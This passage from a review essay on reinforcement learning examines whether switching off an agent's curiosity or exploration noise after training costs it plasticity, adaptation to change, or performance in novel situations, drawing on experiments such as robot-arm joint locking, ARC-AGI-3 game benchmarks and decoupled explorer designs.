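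The evidence fits the claim that in PPO agents of this kind, the collapse of exploration noise is a major cause of the loss of plasticity. Grieco and colleagues go further and conclude that $\sigma$ alone can fully explain why the existing remedies work. Their results don't support this broader claim, because they copied the noise of only one remedy, in one simulated task. L2 regularization and continual backpropagation also preserved plasticity in the ImageNet experiment, where the network had no actions and therefore no $\sigma$.

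If engineers set $\sigma$ to exactly zero and kept training, PPO would stop working, because every action would equal $\mu$ and the agent would have no better and worse variations to compare. Other kinds of learning don't depend on random variation in this way. A world model improves by comparing its predictions with what happens, regardless of why the agent acted. The finding therefore applies much more to a robot that refines its movements by trial and error than to the world model of Byrnes's agent. It also concerns exploration noise, which Byrnes doesn't propose to remove.

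### When noise speeds up the loss

More randomness doesn't always help. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) added noise to either the agent's sensor readings or its actions in three simulated walking and running tasks. They trained the agent for a million steps with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that learns from a store of past experience.

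They measured plasticity directly rather than through dormant units or effective rank. At intervals, they took the network that estimates long-run payoffs, added random offsets to its current outputs, and trained it for a fixed number of steps to reproduce the altered values. Plasticity was the share of the error that this training removed,

$$P = \frac{L_{\text{before}} - L_{\text{after}}}{L_{\text{before}}},$$

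so a network that cut its error from 0.5 to 0.1 would score 0.8.

For a four-legged running robot, noisier sensor readings led to lower plasticity, and most of the training runs that did no better than random behaviour had lost nearly all of it. The pattern was weaker for a walking humanoid, and some humanoids failed even without noise. On the easiest task, a two-legged runner, noisier readings instead left the network more plastic on average. Bordne and Biedenkapp suggest that a little difficulty kept the runner from settling early on simple behaviour. Noise in the actions had similar effects, but only at the highest level they tried.

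In the four-legged robot's worst runs, the main failure was that the network's estimates of future payoffs grew out of control, not that it gradually lost plasticity. Noise made this runaway growth more likely. Periodically resetting the networks to fresh random weights helped on the two harder tasks, and it helped more as the sensor readings got noisier.

These results don't contradict the ant experiments, because the noise came from the environment. An agent that varies its own movements can connect the result to the movement it made, but when the environment adds the noise, the agent may credit the result to an action it didn't quite take or learn from a situation it misperceived. The studies also used different algorithms, and Bordne and Biedenkapp left the effect of exploration to future work. Still, their results are a reason not to assume that randomness in an agent's experience preserves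 plasticity. Whether it does depends on the task and on where the randomness enters.

### Resuming learning after a pause

Many developers would be most interested in a third possibility, in which they freeze a competent agent, run it for months and then train it again when something changes. The pause does no damage, because the weights don't change. How well the agent then learns depends on the state in which earlier training left the network and on how much the agent explores when training resumes.

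The evidence is mixed on whether earlier training helps a network learn from new data. In the experiment with 100 categories, the experienced network learned better than a new one for the first few rounds, so a developer who resumes training only occasionally may benefit from the earlier training. But Ash and Adams, whose work Dohare and colleagues cite, found that training a network on part of a dataset first could leave it much less accurate in the end than training it once on everything. When developers have substantial new data, they usually discard the old network and train a new one on the old and new data together, which can cost millions of dollars each time for a large language model.

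The closest evidence on how much to explore after resuming comes from Grieco and colleagues' experiment with a simulated robot arm. They trained the arm, which had seven joints, to move its hand to a target position and orientation. They then locked the joint at the base, so the arm had to learn to reach its targets without it, and continued training for 500 rounds. Training did not pause in between, but a frozen network would have been in the same state when training resumed.

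In one version, they reset $\sigma$ to its initial value of 1.0 when they locked the joint, but kept the learned weights. In the others, they didn't reset $\sigma$ and instead varied the strength of an entropy bonus, a term in the training objective that favours more random actions. Across 30 simulated runs of each version, the arms with more noise adapted much better, and resetting $\sigma$ solved the task within about 100 rounds.

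Next they tested one trained policy for each version on a real arm, using the same 50 targets and with the noise switched off. The score combines position and orientation errors, and a perfect placement scores 0.1.

| Treatment of $\sigma$ after the joint locked | Average score on the real arm | Standard deviation across targets |
|---|---|---|
| Reset to 1.0 | 0.045 | 0.018 |
| Largest entropy bonus (0.01) | −0.009 | 0.030 |
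| Small entropy bonus (0.001) | −0.012 | 0.031 |
| No entropy bonus | −0.013 | 0.031 |

The reset arm was also more consistent from target to target. The differences are far too large to be chance variation between targets, but the real-arm test used only one policy per version, so it can't show how much results vary between training runs. The simulations provide better evidence of that variation.

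It's less clear that the arms with little noise had lost plasticity in the strict sense. As Dohare and colleagues point out, an agent's ability to learn is hard to separate from its ability to generate informative data. Raising $\sigma$ both makes the updates more stable and makes the arm try more varied movements. An arm that barely varies its movements might fail to discover how to work around the locked joint even if its network could easily learn the solution. One way to tell would be to train the low-noise network on the reset arm's movements. If it learned quickly, it had only lacked useful experience.

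Both explanations have the same practical consequence for someone deploying the arm. An agent that resumes learning with almost no exploration noise may fail to adapt, but this loss can be reversible. The reset arm recovered without new weights, a curiosity reward or any exploration during its previous use. This is a much smaller loss of capability than a permanent one, and it affects only developers who don't turn the noise back up.

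The recovery took a lot of exploration. Grieco and colleagues trained 4,096 simulated arms in parallel, and 100 rounds amount to about 91 hours of arm movement. A simulator can generate this experience quickly and without breaking anything. Without an accurate simulation of the changed robot, an engineer would have to collect the experience on the real one, with $\sigma$ back at the level of an untrained arm.

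## Novel situations and exploration at test time

The robot arm had to relearn its movements because the experimenters had locked one of its joints. An agent can also fail when neither it nor the world has changed, because it is brittle to novelty and meets a situation its training didn't cover. Suppose a household robot has only ever opened sliding cupboards and gives up at the first one with hinges. It never had a correct belief about hinged cupboards, so its world model isn't out of date.

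An agent that explores widely in training meets more situations, so fewer are new to it later. After deployment, which researchers often call test time, an agent can also try things in an unfamiliar situation to find out how it works. If developers stop its exploration at deployment, the agent keeps its broad experience but can no longer investigate new situations this way.

### Not knowing which environment it is

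Standard training methods assume that an agent can see everything it needs to choose well. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that this assumption fails in new situations, even when the agent fully observes its current state.

One example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can follow a hand-drawn map, which shows the right enclosure, or it can peek through the windows, which works 95 per cent of the time in any zoo. The robot learns to read every map from the training zoos perfectly, so standard training teaches it to rely on the map instead of peeking. But a robot that has seen only a few maps will misread some new ones. If it misreads more than 5 per cent of them, it would do better to peek.

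The map contains the answer, but the robot can't read this particular map. Ghosh and colleagues therefore treat the agent as if it can't see which of several possible environments it is in. They call this problem the epistemic POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the whole state, and "epistemic" refers to the agent's lack of knowledge.

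Formally, the agent has some training data $D$ and a belief about which environments $M$ are consistent with them. Its expected performance at test time is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big],$$

where $J_M(\pi)$ is the return that policy $\pi$ would earn in environment $M$. The equation holds if the agent's initial beliefs were reasonable. The best policy is the one with the highest average over all the environments that might be the real one, which can differ from the best policy for any single one of them.

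### Trying the other option

Suppose the household robot comes to an unfamiliar door that opens either by pushing or by pulling, and its training makes it 60 per cent confident that pushing will work. A policy that always takes the likelier action pushes. If the door doesn't move, the robot sees the same door as before, so it pushes again. It gets through 60 per cent of such doors and stays stuck at the rest. A robot that pulls after a failed push gets through all of them in at most two tries.

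The better robot only has to remember that it has already pushed, which requires no new training. Without memory, its best option would be to choose at random each time. Ghosh and colleagues show that it should pick each action with a probability proportional to the square root of its confidence that the action will work, which here means pushing about 55 per cent of the time and pulling 45 per cent. It would eventually get through every door, after 0.98 failed attempts on average, compared with 0.4 for the robot that remembers.

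Ghosh and colleagues trained agents to name the item of clothing in a picture. An agent lost a point for each wrong answer and could keep guessing until it was right. An agent trained with a standard algorithm learned to give one fixed answer to each picture, so when it was wrong about a new picture, it repeated the same answer at every step. A version that guessed at random after a first mistake did better on new pictures, as did a version that worked down its list of guesses in order of confidence. All three had performed equally well in training, so no one could have predicted the difference from their training scores.

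In these examples, trying the other option after a failure sacrifices no reward, because that option is then the most likely to succeed. Probing can be worthwhile even when it reduces the immediate reward. Suppose a wrong attempt sets off an alarm and ends the errand, a right one earns 1, and the robot can first read a sign on the door, which reduces its reward by 0.1. Guessing earns 0.6 on average, and reading the sign first earns 0.9. A robot that already knew which way the door opened would never read the sign. Ghosh and colleagues prove more generally that the best policy for an uncertain agent may take actions that are suboptimal in every environment the agent thinks possible. An algorithm that looks for the best policy in one assumed environment won't find such an action.

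The robot should read the sign only when its chance of error is greater than the penalty for reading. If it is 98 per cent confident about a door, it should just push. Ghosh and colleagues prove that adding randomness to an agent's choices without regard to what the agent is unsure about can do arbitrarily badly, so leaving the exploration noise on does not reliably protect the agent in novel situations.

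Their own remedy trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises each for straying from a combined policy, which keeps every action that at least one of the four favours. With 200 training levels, the combined policy was tested on four games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates levels automatically. It beat PPO on unseen levels in three games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 training levels in a maze game, PPO got worse on new mazes as it trained and finished below its random starting point, but the combined policy did not decline in this way.

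The zookeeper is a problem for Byrnes's account, in which a mature agent looks for information because doing so has helped it before. The zookeeper could not learn this habit because it mastered its training zoos so thoroughly that looking for information never helped. Developers can avoid this by training an agent in enough varied situations that it often doesn't know the answer. Ghosh and colleagues did not test a curiosity reward, so their results don't show whether one would help the habit form.

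### Exploring widely during training

Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied the effect of broad experience in a five-by-five grid, which is small enough that the agent needs no neural network. In training, the agent always starts in one corner, and the goal is four steps away along the edge. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 2, and each step that doesn't reach it gives −0.04. At test time, the agent starts in the corner diagonally opposite the goal, eight steps away.

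They compared two versions of Q-learning. One usually took the best-looking action and sometimes a random one. The other chose the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(s,a)}},$$

where $t$ is the number of steps so far, $N(s,a)$ is how often the agent has tried that action there, and $c$ sets the strength of the bonus. Like the bonus in Dyna-Q+, it draws the agent towards neglected actions.

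Jiang and colleagues ran each version 100 times, with 1,000 episodes per run and the best of ten settings for each version. Both agents quickly learned the best route from the training corner. From the new corner, the agent with the bonus reliably took the best route, while the agent without it did worse and its results varied widely between runs. It had rarely visited the far side of the grid, so its estimates there were poor. This did not hurt it in training, because the best route from the training corner never goes near those squares.

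They then built EDE, a version for neural networks. It trains several copies of the part of the network that estimates payoffs and explores where the copies disagree, since disagreement suggests that more data would help. On Procgen, its median score on the full range of levels was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the algorithm it builds on. The average of the middle half of its scores, which is less sensitive to outliers, was more than twice as high. The type of exploration mattered a great deal, as two methods that explored wherever there was uncertainty of any kind, including the kind that no amount of data can remove, did worse than an ordinary algorithm that used neither.

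On Crafter, a survival game that generates a new world for each attempt, EDE scored 11.7 per cent after a million steps, compared with 4.3 per cent for Rainbow, the algorithm it modified, and 10.0 per cent for DreamerV2. But Crafter supplies practically endless training worlds, so it doesn't test performance on new worlds separately from training. Better exploration also speeds up training, which probably explains part of the gain on both benchmarks.

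A more specific limitation of the grid, as *Explore-Go* (2024) points out, is that the agent could have reached the test corner during training, so an agent that explores thoroughly has already practised there. Jiang and colleagues argue that the benefit can extend to situations the agent could not have reached, because a network may represent reachable and unreachable situations in similar ways. *Explore-Go* attributes part of the gain to this indirect effect, in which varied experience teaches the network better representations.

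These results support using a curiosity reward early in training, as Byrnes proposes, and they aren't evidence against removing it later. The agent in the grid explored before the test and learned enough to get home from the new corner. If the experimenters had instead moved the goal to a square where the agent had never found a reward, the agent would have had to search for it.

### Games without instructions

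ARC-AGI-3 tests this kind of searching with 135 small video games, which the ARC Prize Foundation's studio made to be unlike existing games and unlike one another (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine rules that the player had to discover in earlier ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed.

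Models receive a prompt that says little more than that they are playing a game and should try to win. Any probing they do is therefore meant to gather information to help them win. Language models play with frozen weights, so they can keep what they learn about a game only in their context.

For each level, the score compares the number of actions the model used, $a$, with a human baseline, $h$, taken from one of the better first-time players:

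$$S = \min\Big(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\Big)^2.$$

Moves made to find out how the game works count the same as moves made to win. If the human needed 10 actions and the model uses 10 for experiments and 10 for the solution, it scores 25 per cent for the level. Thinking does not lower the score. Later levels carry more weight. The foundation stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as the median human, when it could score at most 4 per cent for the level.

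Earlier contests had looser step limits. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), which proposes a method for a six-game preview, describes limits that allowed up to 96,000 steps in one game, with the number of actions used only to break ties. ARC Prize later found that random search could beat some of the preview games. For the 2026 games, it required that a million random steps beat no level after the first.

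Scores on games that developers can't see rose very quickly during 2026. All but the last row of the table come from the foundation's standard harness, the program that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, revised April | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | Standard | 0.43% |
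| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

### Where the early models went wrong

The models at the bottom of this range did explore. ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 replays and records of the models' reasoning for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and found that the models often noticed what an action did but failed to work out what it was for. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 had learned by its fourth step that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth it had seen another key pour paint, but it never combined the two actions to reproduce the target pattern.

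Models also mistook the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris or Breakout, and spent their actions testing rules from the wrong game. Sometimes an early success misled them. Opus 4.7 beat the first level of another game in 37 actions using the mistaken rule that a click teleported its character. The rule didn't work on the next level, but the model kept using it until it ran out of moves.

GPT-5.5 tended to have the opposite problem. It considered more explanations, sometimes including the right one, but didn't stick with any of them long enough to act on it. More exploration would have done little for either model, because both needed to draw better conclusions from what they had already seen.

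### Keeping the results of a probe

The gap between Astra's two scores comes from how much the model could remember. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI built for its own models to preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and to compress the earlier part of the conversation when it gets too long.

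The two headline scores also come from different amounts of reasoning. At the same maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 98.6 per cent with the adapter, which also cost about a third less to run. With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered, and Astra still scored 96.7 per cent with reasoning set to "none".

An experiment on an older model shows the same effect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest material once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compressed old material, the model's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3 to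 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

OpenAI has an interest in its models scoring well, and the public games are a weak test. *Explore Before You Solve* (Liew, 2026) reports that strategies requiring no intelligence can reach all 25 games, ten of them in a single blind step and eight by repeating one action 50 to 200 times. But both runs used the same model and games, so easy games alone can't explain a threefold difference.

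A harness can also raise scores by supplying knowledge that the model should have discovered itself. The foundation found that a hand-built harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent in one game but left it at 0 in another. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, objects to such harnesses. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he accepts general settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for the benchmark. The adapter's memory features meet those conditions. Even so, the gap between Sol's 7.8 per cent and Astra's 99.9 is not a valid measure of progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own earlier coverage made this comparison. With the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent.

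These results are encouraging for an agent with frozen weights. Astra worked out unfamiliar rules and used them in later levels, wasting few moves. At maximum reasoning with the adapter, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a leading model understood a game, it generally played about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more exploratory moves than people even when it won.

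The test doesn't measure how much capability Astra would lose if it stopped exploring, because every version that played was allowed to experiment. The checks with random play suggest the loss would be large in these games, since a player that learned nothing from its moves would rarely get past the opening level. The loss would be much smaller for a player that could guess the rules at sight.

### Exploring well or recognising the puzzle

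Developers knew the format of ARC-AGI-3 by the time they built the later models, so those models may have practised on similar puzzles. A model that had practised on thousands of them would need fewer experiments because it would already know which rules to expect.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes some evidence for this from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning. Claude Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it scored lower than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on data from the same genre, though his test can't identify what data Anthropic used. Witness is also a small benchmark and doesn't cover Astra.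 But a low action count could reflect either good experiments or a good guess, and an agent that guesses well is still brittle when its guess is wrong.

*A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) reports that researchers have used bandits to find out when prompting alone is enough for a language model to explore well in context and when it also needs an explicit bandit algorithm. ARC-AGI-3 can't answer that question because its games are deterministic. If a key rotates an object once, it will do so again in the same situation, so one press is enough to learn the key's effect there.

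Many useful experiments have noisier results than the games in ARC-AGI-3. Suppose an agent is choosing between two suppliers, one of which delivers late 20 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent. After five orders from each, there is about a 50 per cent chance that the worse supplier has been late no more often than the better one. To choose well, the agent has to keep ordering from both for a while and keep count, rather than settle on whichever happened to start well. An agent could beat every game in ARC-AGI-3 without being able to make this kind of choice well.

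## Ways to recover the losses without a curiosity reward

An agent comparing two unreliable suppliers doesn't need a curiosity reward to keep ordering from both if it can work out that the extra orders will pay for themselves. Designers can also retrain an agent on new data, run a separate explorer, pool experience from people or from many copies of the agent, or have the agent explore when an alarm detects a change. None of these methods covers all three losses: an outdated world model, reduced plasticity and poor performance in new situations.

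### Seeking information as a means to an end

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* that people confuse three meanings of curiosity. It can be a pleasure that humans value for its own sake, a drive that evolution used to make them investigate things, or a set of behaviours that help in figuring out the world. A capable AI probably needs the behaviours, such as noticing when something surprises it and investigating until it finds an explanation, but it could have them without the drive or the pleasure. Soares compares this to how an AI could avoid walking in front of a truck because it couldn't fetch the coffee afterwards, without fearing death.

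This argument concerns what is possible and leaves open whether training would produce such an agent. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argues in *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play* that it would, provided that exploring raises the agent's reward. For that to happen, the environment must be unpredictable enough that the agent can't memorize the answer, but predictable enough that information is still useful when the agent gets it. The agent must also remember what it finds, be able to act on it, and live long enough to make up for the reward it lost by exploring. If any of these conditions fails, curiosity is no longer useful and training won't produce it.

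One commenter on Soares's post grants that a superintelligent agent could arrive at curious behaviour through planning, but objects that it would first have to become that capable, and that a curiosity drive is a very effective way to do so. Byrnes would agree, since he wants to keep the drive early in training.

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tested a version of Branwen's claim. They trained a small language model to play three-armed bandits for reward alone, with no bonus for exploring. The payoffs stayed the same for a random number of rounds and then changed. They also trained it to cross a simulated frozen lake with holes in the ice, where the layout stayed the same for several attempts. In the table, random play scores 0 and a player that already knows the best choice scores 1.

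| Average rounds before the game changes | Bandit, trained model | Bandit, Thompson sampling | Frozen lake, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.04 | −0.07 | −0.05 |

The model also needed memory. When Rentschler and Roberts cut its context from 1,024 tokens (the chunks of text a language model reads) to 32, its bandit score fell to about zero. On the lake, where each attempt takes more steps, cutting the context to 256 was enough to lower the score from 0.67 to 0.12.

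The top rows show that a model trained only on reward can learn to gather information and use it. The bottom row is weaker evidence that exploration disappears when it stops being useful. No player could beat random play in a game that changes every round, so a low score there doesn't show whether the model was still exploring.

The researchers also supplied much of the exploration. They trained the model on records of uniformly random play and filled its context with more random play before each test. The model therefore never had to learn from its own choices that exploring is useful. Byrnes's agent would have to learn this, with a curiosity reward to get it started.

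### When the agent is wrong about change

In the coin game, the agent that probed coin 2 about every 130 steps needed no curiosity reward because it knew how often someone replaced the coin. If the coin has a 0.001 chance of replacement at each step but another agent is certain that nobody ever replaces it, that agent stops probing once a toss of coin 2 gives tails. It expects every further toss of coin 2 to give tails, so a probe would lose 0.8 and teach it nothing. It tosses coin 1 forever and earns 0.8 per step, while the prober earns 0.894.

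The agent never learns that coins change, because coin 1 behaves exactly as it expects. If the first toss had happened to come up heads, it would have kept tossing coin 2 and discovered its error when a replacement came up tails, which it had thought impossible.

An agent that makes the opposite mistake, believing the chance of replacement is 0.3 per step, will also stay with coin 1, because at that rate a probe isn't worth making. It too never collects the evidence that would correct its estimate. Kumar and colleagues describe a version of the game in which the agent doesn't know the rate, and argue that it has to learn the rate to decide how to explore. But it can only learn the rate by tossing coin 2.

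The best reply is that a sensible agent would not be certain. Suppose it gives a probability $d$ to the possibility that someone replaces the coin at a rate of 0.001, and otherwise expects the coin to stay the same. If it waits several thousand steps after a failure, a probe finds a winner with probability of about $d/2$. A winner gives 2,000 heads on average, each worth 0.2 more than a toss of coin 1, and the visit ends with one tail, which loses 0.8. The expected gain is therefore

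$$\frac{d}{2} \times 2{,}000 \times 0.2 - 0.8 = 200d - 0.8,$$

which is positive when $d$ is greater than 0.004. An agent with a long life ahead of it should therefore probe even if it is 99.5 per cent sure that the coin never changes. The true threshold is lower still, because the formula leaves out the value of knowing that later probes will also pay.

Doubt doesn't remove the problem entirely. Each well-spaced probe that fails halves the odds that the coin changes. An agent that starts with a doubt of 5 per cent and follows the formula will give up after four failed probes. If the coin does change, all four will fail about one time in 16, and the agent will be stuck with coin 1 for good. An agent that counted the value of later probes would keep probing for longer.

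A general-purpose agent has probably seen doors, prices and suppliers change, which gives it reason to doubt that an unfamiliar thing will stay the same. An agent that had learned everything in a simulator where nothing changed would lack that reason. The variety of the training environments therefore matters, as it did for the zookeeper that never learned to check its map.

### Curiosity as insurance

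A bonus for neglected actions, like the one in Dyna-Q+, would protect an agent with the wrong belief. Suppose the designers add $0.07\sqrt{\tau}$ to the value of coin 2 after $\tau$ steps without a toss. The bonus exceeds 0.8 after 131 steps, so the agent probes at almost the best time whatever it believes about replacement. If coin 2 is a permanent loser, the agent loses 0.8 every 131 steps, or about 0.006 per step. If someone replaces it at the rate of 0.001, the agent gains 0.094 per step. The bonus is worth having if the designers think there is more than about a 6 per cent chance that coin 2 is replaced at that rate.

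This is a reason to leave some curiosity switched on in an agent that can't question its own beliefs about change. However, designers could get the same protection from a rule to recheck coin 2 every 130 steps. Any interval between 50 and 500 steps earns nearly as much. Businesses often do something similar, for example by asking suppliers for new quotes once a year. But someone has to decide in advance what to recheck, whereas a curiosity bonus applies to everything the agent has neglected, including things nobody thought to list.

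The same consideration applies to agents that reason well but have limited time or computing power. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) builds on earlier findings that when an agent is limited in its ability to achieve its goals, its designer can benefit from giving it goals that differ from the designer's own. For example, an agent that can only plan ten steps ahead will miss the benefit of a test if that benefit comes a thousand steps later. A reward for running the test can make up for this limit. Soares's argument is about minds capable enough to work out when to investigate, so it doesn't settle what designers should do with less capable ones.

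In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) compared a learned reward with two standard curiosity rewards. They trained the learned reward over many simulated lifetimes to maximize the task reward that new agents collected over a whole lifetime. In one test, an agent had 200 attempts to reach a hidden goal that stayed in the same place. The learned reward encouraged it to visit new squares until it found the goal, and then to return there without exploring further. The curiosity rewards also encouraged exploration, but kept distracting the agent after it had found the goal.

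In another test, two objects swapped values every 250 attempts. A few attempts before each swap, the learned reward began to discourage the agent from choosing the better object. This made the agent's behaviour more random, which helped it adapt quickly. The test shows that a reward can encode a known pattern of change, but because the swaps were regular, it does not show that a reward can prepare an agent for unexpected changes.

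Zheng and colleagues then tested an agent with no curiosity reward. It was a network with memory, trained to maximize task reward over whole lifetimes, so it explored as a means to that reward. It did better than the agents that used the learned reward because it started each lifetime with useful habits, while they started from scratch. But it did poorly when the experimenters reversed the movement commands, so that "left" moved it right and "up" moved it down. The learned reward still worked for new agents with reversed commands, because it depended on where an agent went, not on which command took it there.

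A habit of seeking information can therefore fail when the agent's body or tools change, even though the reasons for seeking information have not. The comparison slightly favors the learned reward, because the agents that had it could relearn their movements in each lifetime. Byrnes's agent would also keep learning, so it might recover in the same way.

### A separate explorer

Instead of giving one agent two motives, designers can train one part of a system to explore and another to do the task. Morere and Ramos (2020), in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, did this within a single agent. The usual method adds the exploration reward to the task reward and learns one set of estimates from the total. Their agent keeps two sets, $Q(s,a)$ for future task reward and $U(s,a)$ for future exploration reward, and chooses the action with the highest value of

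$$Q(s,a) + \kappa\, U(s,a).$$

Setting $\kappa$ to zero stops exploration immediately, and $Q$ contains only task reward. If the bonus is instead added to the task reward, switching it off affects only future rewards, and the agent's estimates still include the bonuses it has already received.

Adding exploration rewards to task rewards in a single estimate can make an agent prefer a useless action to the right one. Morere and Ramos gave an exploration reward of 0 for an action the agent had not tried before in that situation and −1 for a repeat. As a made-up example, suppose the right action is worth 0.9 in task reward, but the agent has repeated it so often that its estimate includes a penalty of 2. The summed estimate is −1.1, so the agent prefers a useless action with a task value of −0.1 and no penalty.

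They tested both designs on a simulated taxi that has to find a passenger on a five-by-five grid, pick them up and drop them at the right place. Delivery earned a reward of 1, and each attempt to pick up or drop off in the wrong place lost 0.1. After each training trip, the agent made five test trips with exploration turned off. Once all five scored above 0.1, it stopped exploring permanently.

| Agent | How often it reached the target | Average trips to reach it | Average return after it stopped exploring |
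|---|---|---|---|
| Random exploration only | Never | – | – |
| Exploration values kept separate | 9 times in 10 | 111 | 0.08 |
| Summed reward | 9 times in 10 | 242 | −33.26 |

When Morere and Ramos instead stopped exploration after a fixed number of trips, the agents with separate values earned close to the best possible return, while those with a summed reward never settled on an acceptable way of driving. The average of 0.08 in the table is less impressive, because a perfect trip earns far more. Returns varied widely between runs, so a few runs must have gone very badly.

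The experiment supports Byrnes's view that programmers can remove a curiosity reward without harming the task if they have kept it separate from the start. It also suggests that abruptly switching off the curiosity reward could damage an agent trained on the sum of the task and curiosity rewards. But the experimenters stopped the agents' learning when they stopped the exploration, so the old bonuses had no chance to fade from the agents' estimates. An agent that kept learning from task reward alone, as Byrnes's would, should gradually correct its estimates, though it might behave badly in the meantime.

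Other researchers have separated the two roles more fully. *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trains a task policy and an exploration policy on the same stored experience and uses only the task policy at test time. The task policy can therefore perform well before exploration is complete. In *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (2021), the exploration policy collects all the training data and the task policy learns from that data using only task reward. This separation made the results less sensitive to the size of the curiosity reward and to how quickly it faded. The main difficulty was that the task policy had to learn from situations and actions unlike those its own choices would produce.

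### Learning from someone else's experience

*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) models its experiment on one from 1963, in which Held and Hein linked two young animals so that both saw the same things but only one controlled their movement. Only the animal in control developed adequate vision.

Ostrovski and colleagues trained two agents with the same design on 57 Atari games. The active agent learned by playing, while the passive agent learned from the same data in the same order but never chose an action during training. The passive agent generally did much worse. After 100 million steps, the two agents rated different actions as best in more than 75 per cent of the situations the active agent encountered.

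The likely cause is that the passive agent's mistakes go uncorrected. The active agent tries the actions it overestimates and sees disappointing results. The passive agent may overestimate an action that the active agent rarely takes, so there is little data to correct the mistake. When the active agent acted more randomly, and so tried more of the actions it thought inferior, the passive agent did better by comparison.

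The performance gap between the passive and active agents shrank substantially when 10 to 20 per cent of the passive agent's training data came from its own play. The gap disappeared when half the data came from its own play and half from the active agent's.

This means that a task agent with a separate explorer shouldn't learn only from the explorer's data. In deployment it wouldn't have to, because it acts all day and produces plenty of its own. Its own data would show it which actions it wrongly thinks are good, and the explorer's would show it good actions it has wrongly dismissed. Someone still has to run the explorer, and it needs access to the world the task agent works in. An explorer in a simulator, for example, wouldn't discover that the owner of a real house has unlocked a door.

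### Retraining on a schedule

Developers can also retrain a deployed agent every few months and keep its weights frozen in between, so that it learns whatever the new data contain, but with a delay. If the laundry robot's developers retrain it every 90 days, and the new data show that a door that saves two minutes a day is now open, the robot will learn of the door 45 days late on average and lose 90 minutes.

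The new data may not show the door. If they come only from the robot's own errands, the robot will have taken the old route every time. The data would help if the robot's camera had filmed the owner carrying a basket through the door.

Retraining a frozen agent on its own records can even make it worse. In another experiment, Ostrovski and colleagues trained an agent and then split it into two copies with identical weights. They froze one copy, which kept playing to generate data, and trained the other on that data. In all but the easiest games, the copy in training started out playing very well but quickly got worse. The data contained thousands of examples of good decisions but little information about the alternatives, so the copy's estimates for the alternatives drifted until it began to choose them.

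The result applies most directly to agents that learn by estimating the payoff of each action. Training the passive network to copy the active network's estimates, including those for actions the active agent didn't take, closed much of the gap between the two. Much of a language model's training is imitation, so the problem may affect it less. For a robot that learns from payoffs, developers could deploy the retrained agent in stages, so that it soon gathers some experience of its own.

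Retraining from a fresh start can also restore plasticity. Kumar and colleagues gave networks a long series of tasks in recognizing handwritten digits. Each new task scrambled the images and labels differently, and the first task returned every other time. One network trained continuously and kept a large store of old examples. Another had the same design, but the experimenters periodically wiped its weights and its store. When computing power was scarce, the wiped network did better, because the other lost plasticity and couldn't both remember everything and keep up with new tasks. The networks didn't choose their data, so the gain came from resetting, not exploring. A full reset erases skills the agent still needs, which matters more for a household robot than for a network that can relearn a digit task quickly.

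### Sharing experience between people and copies

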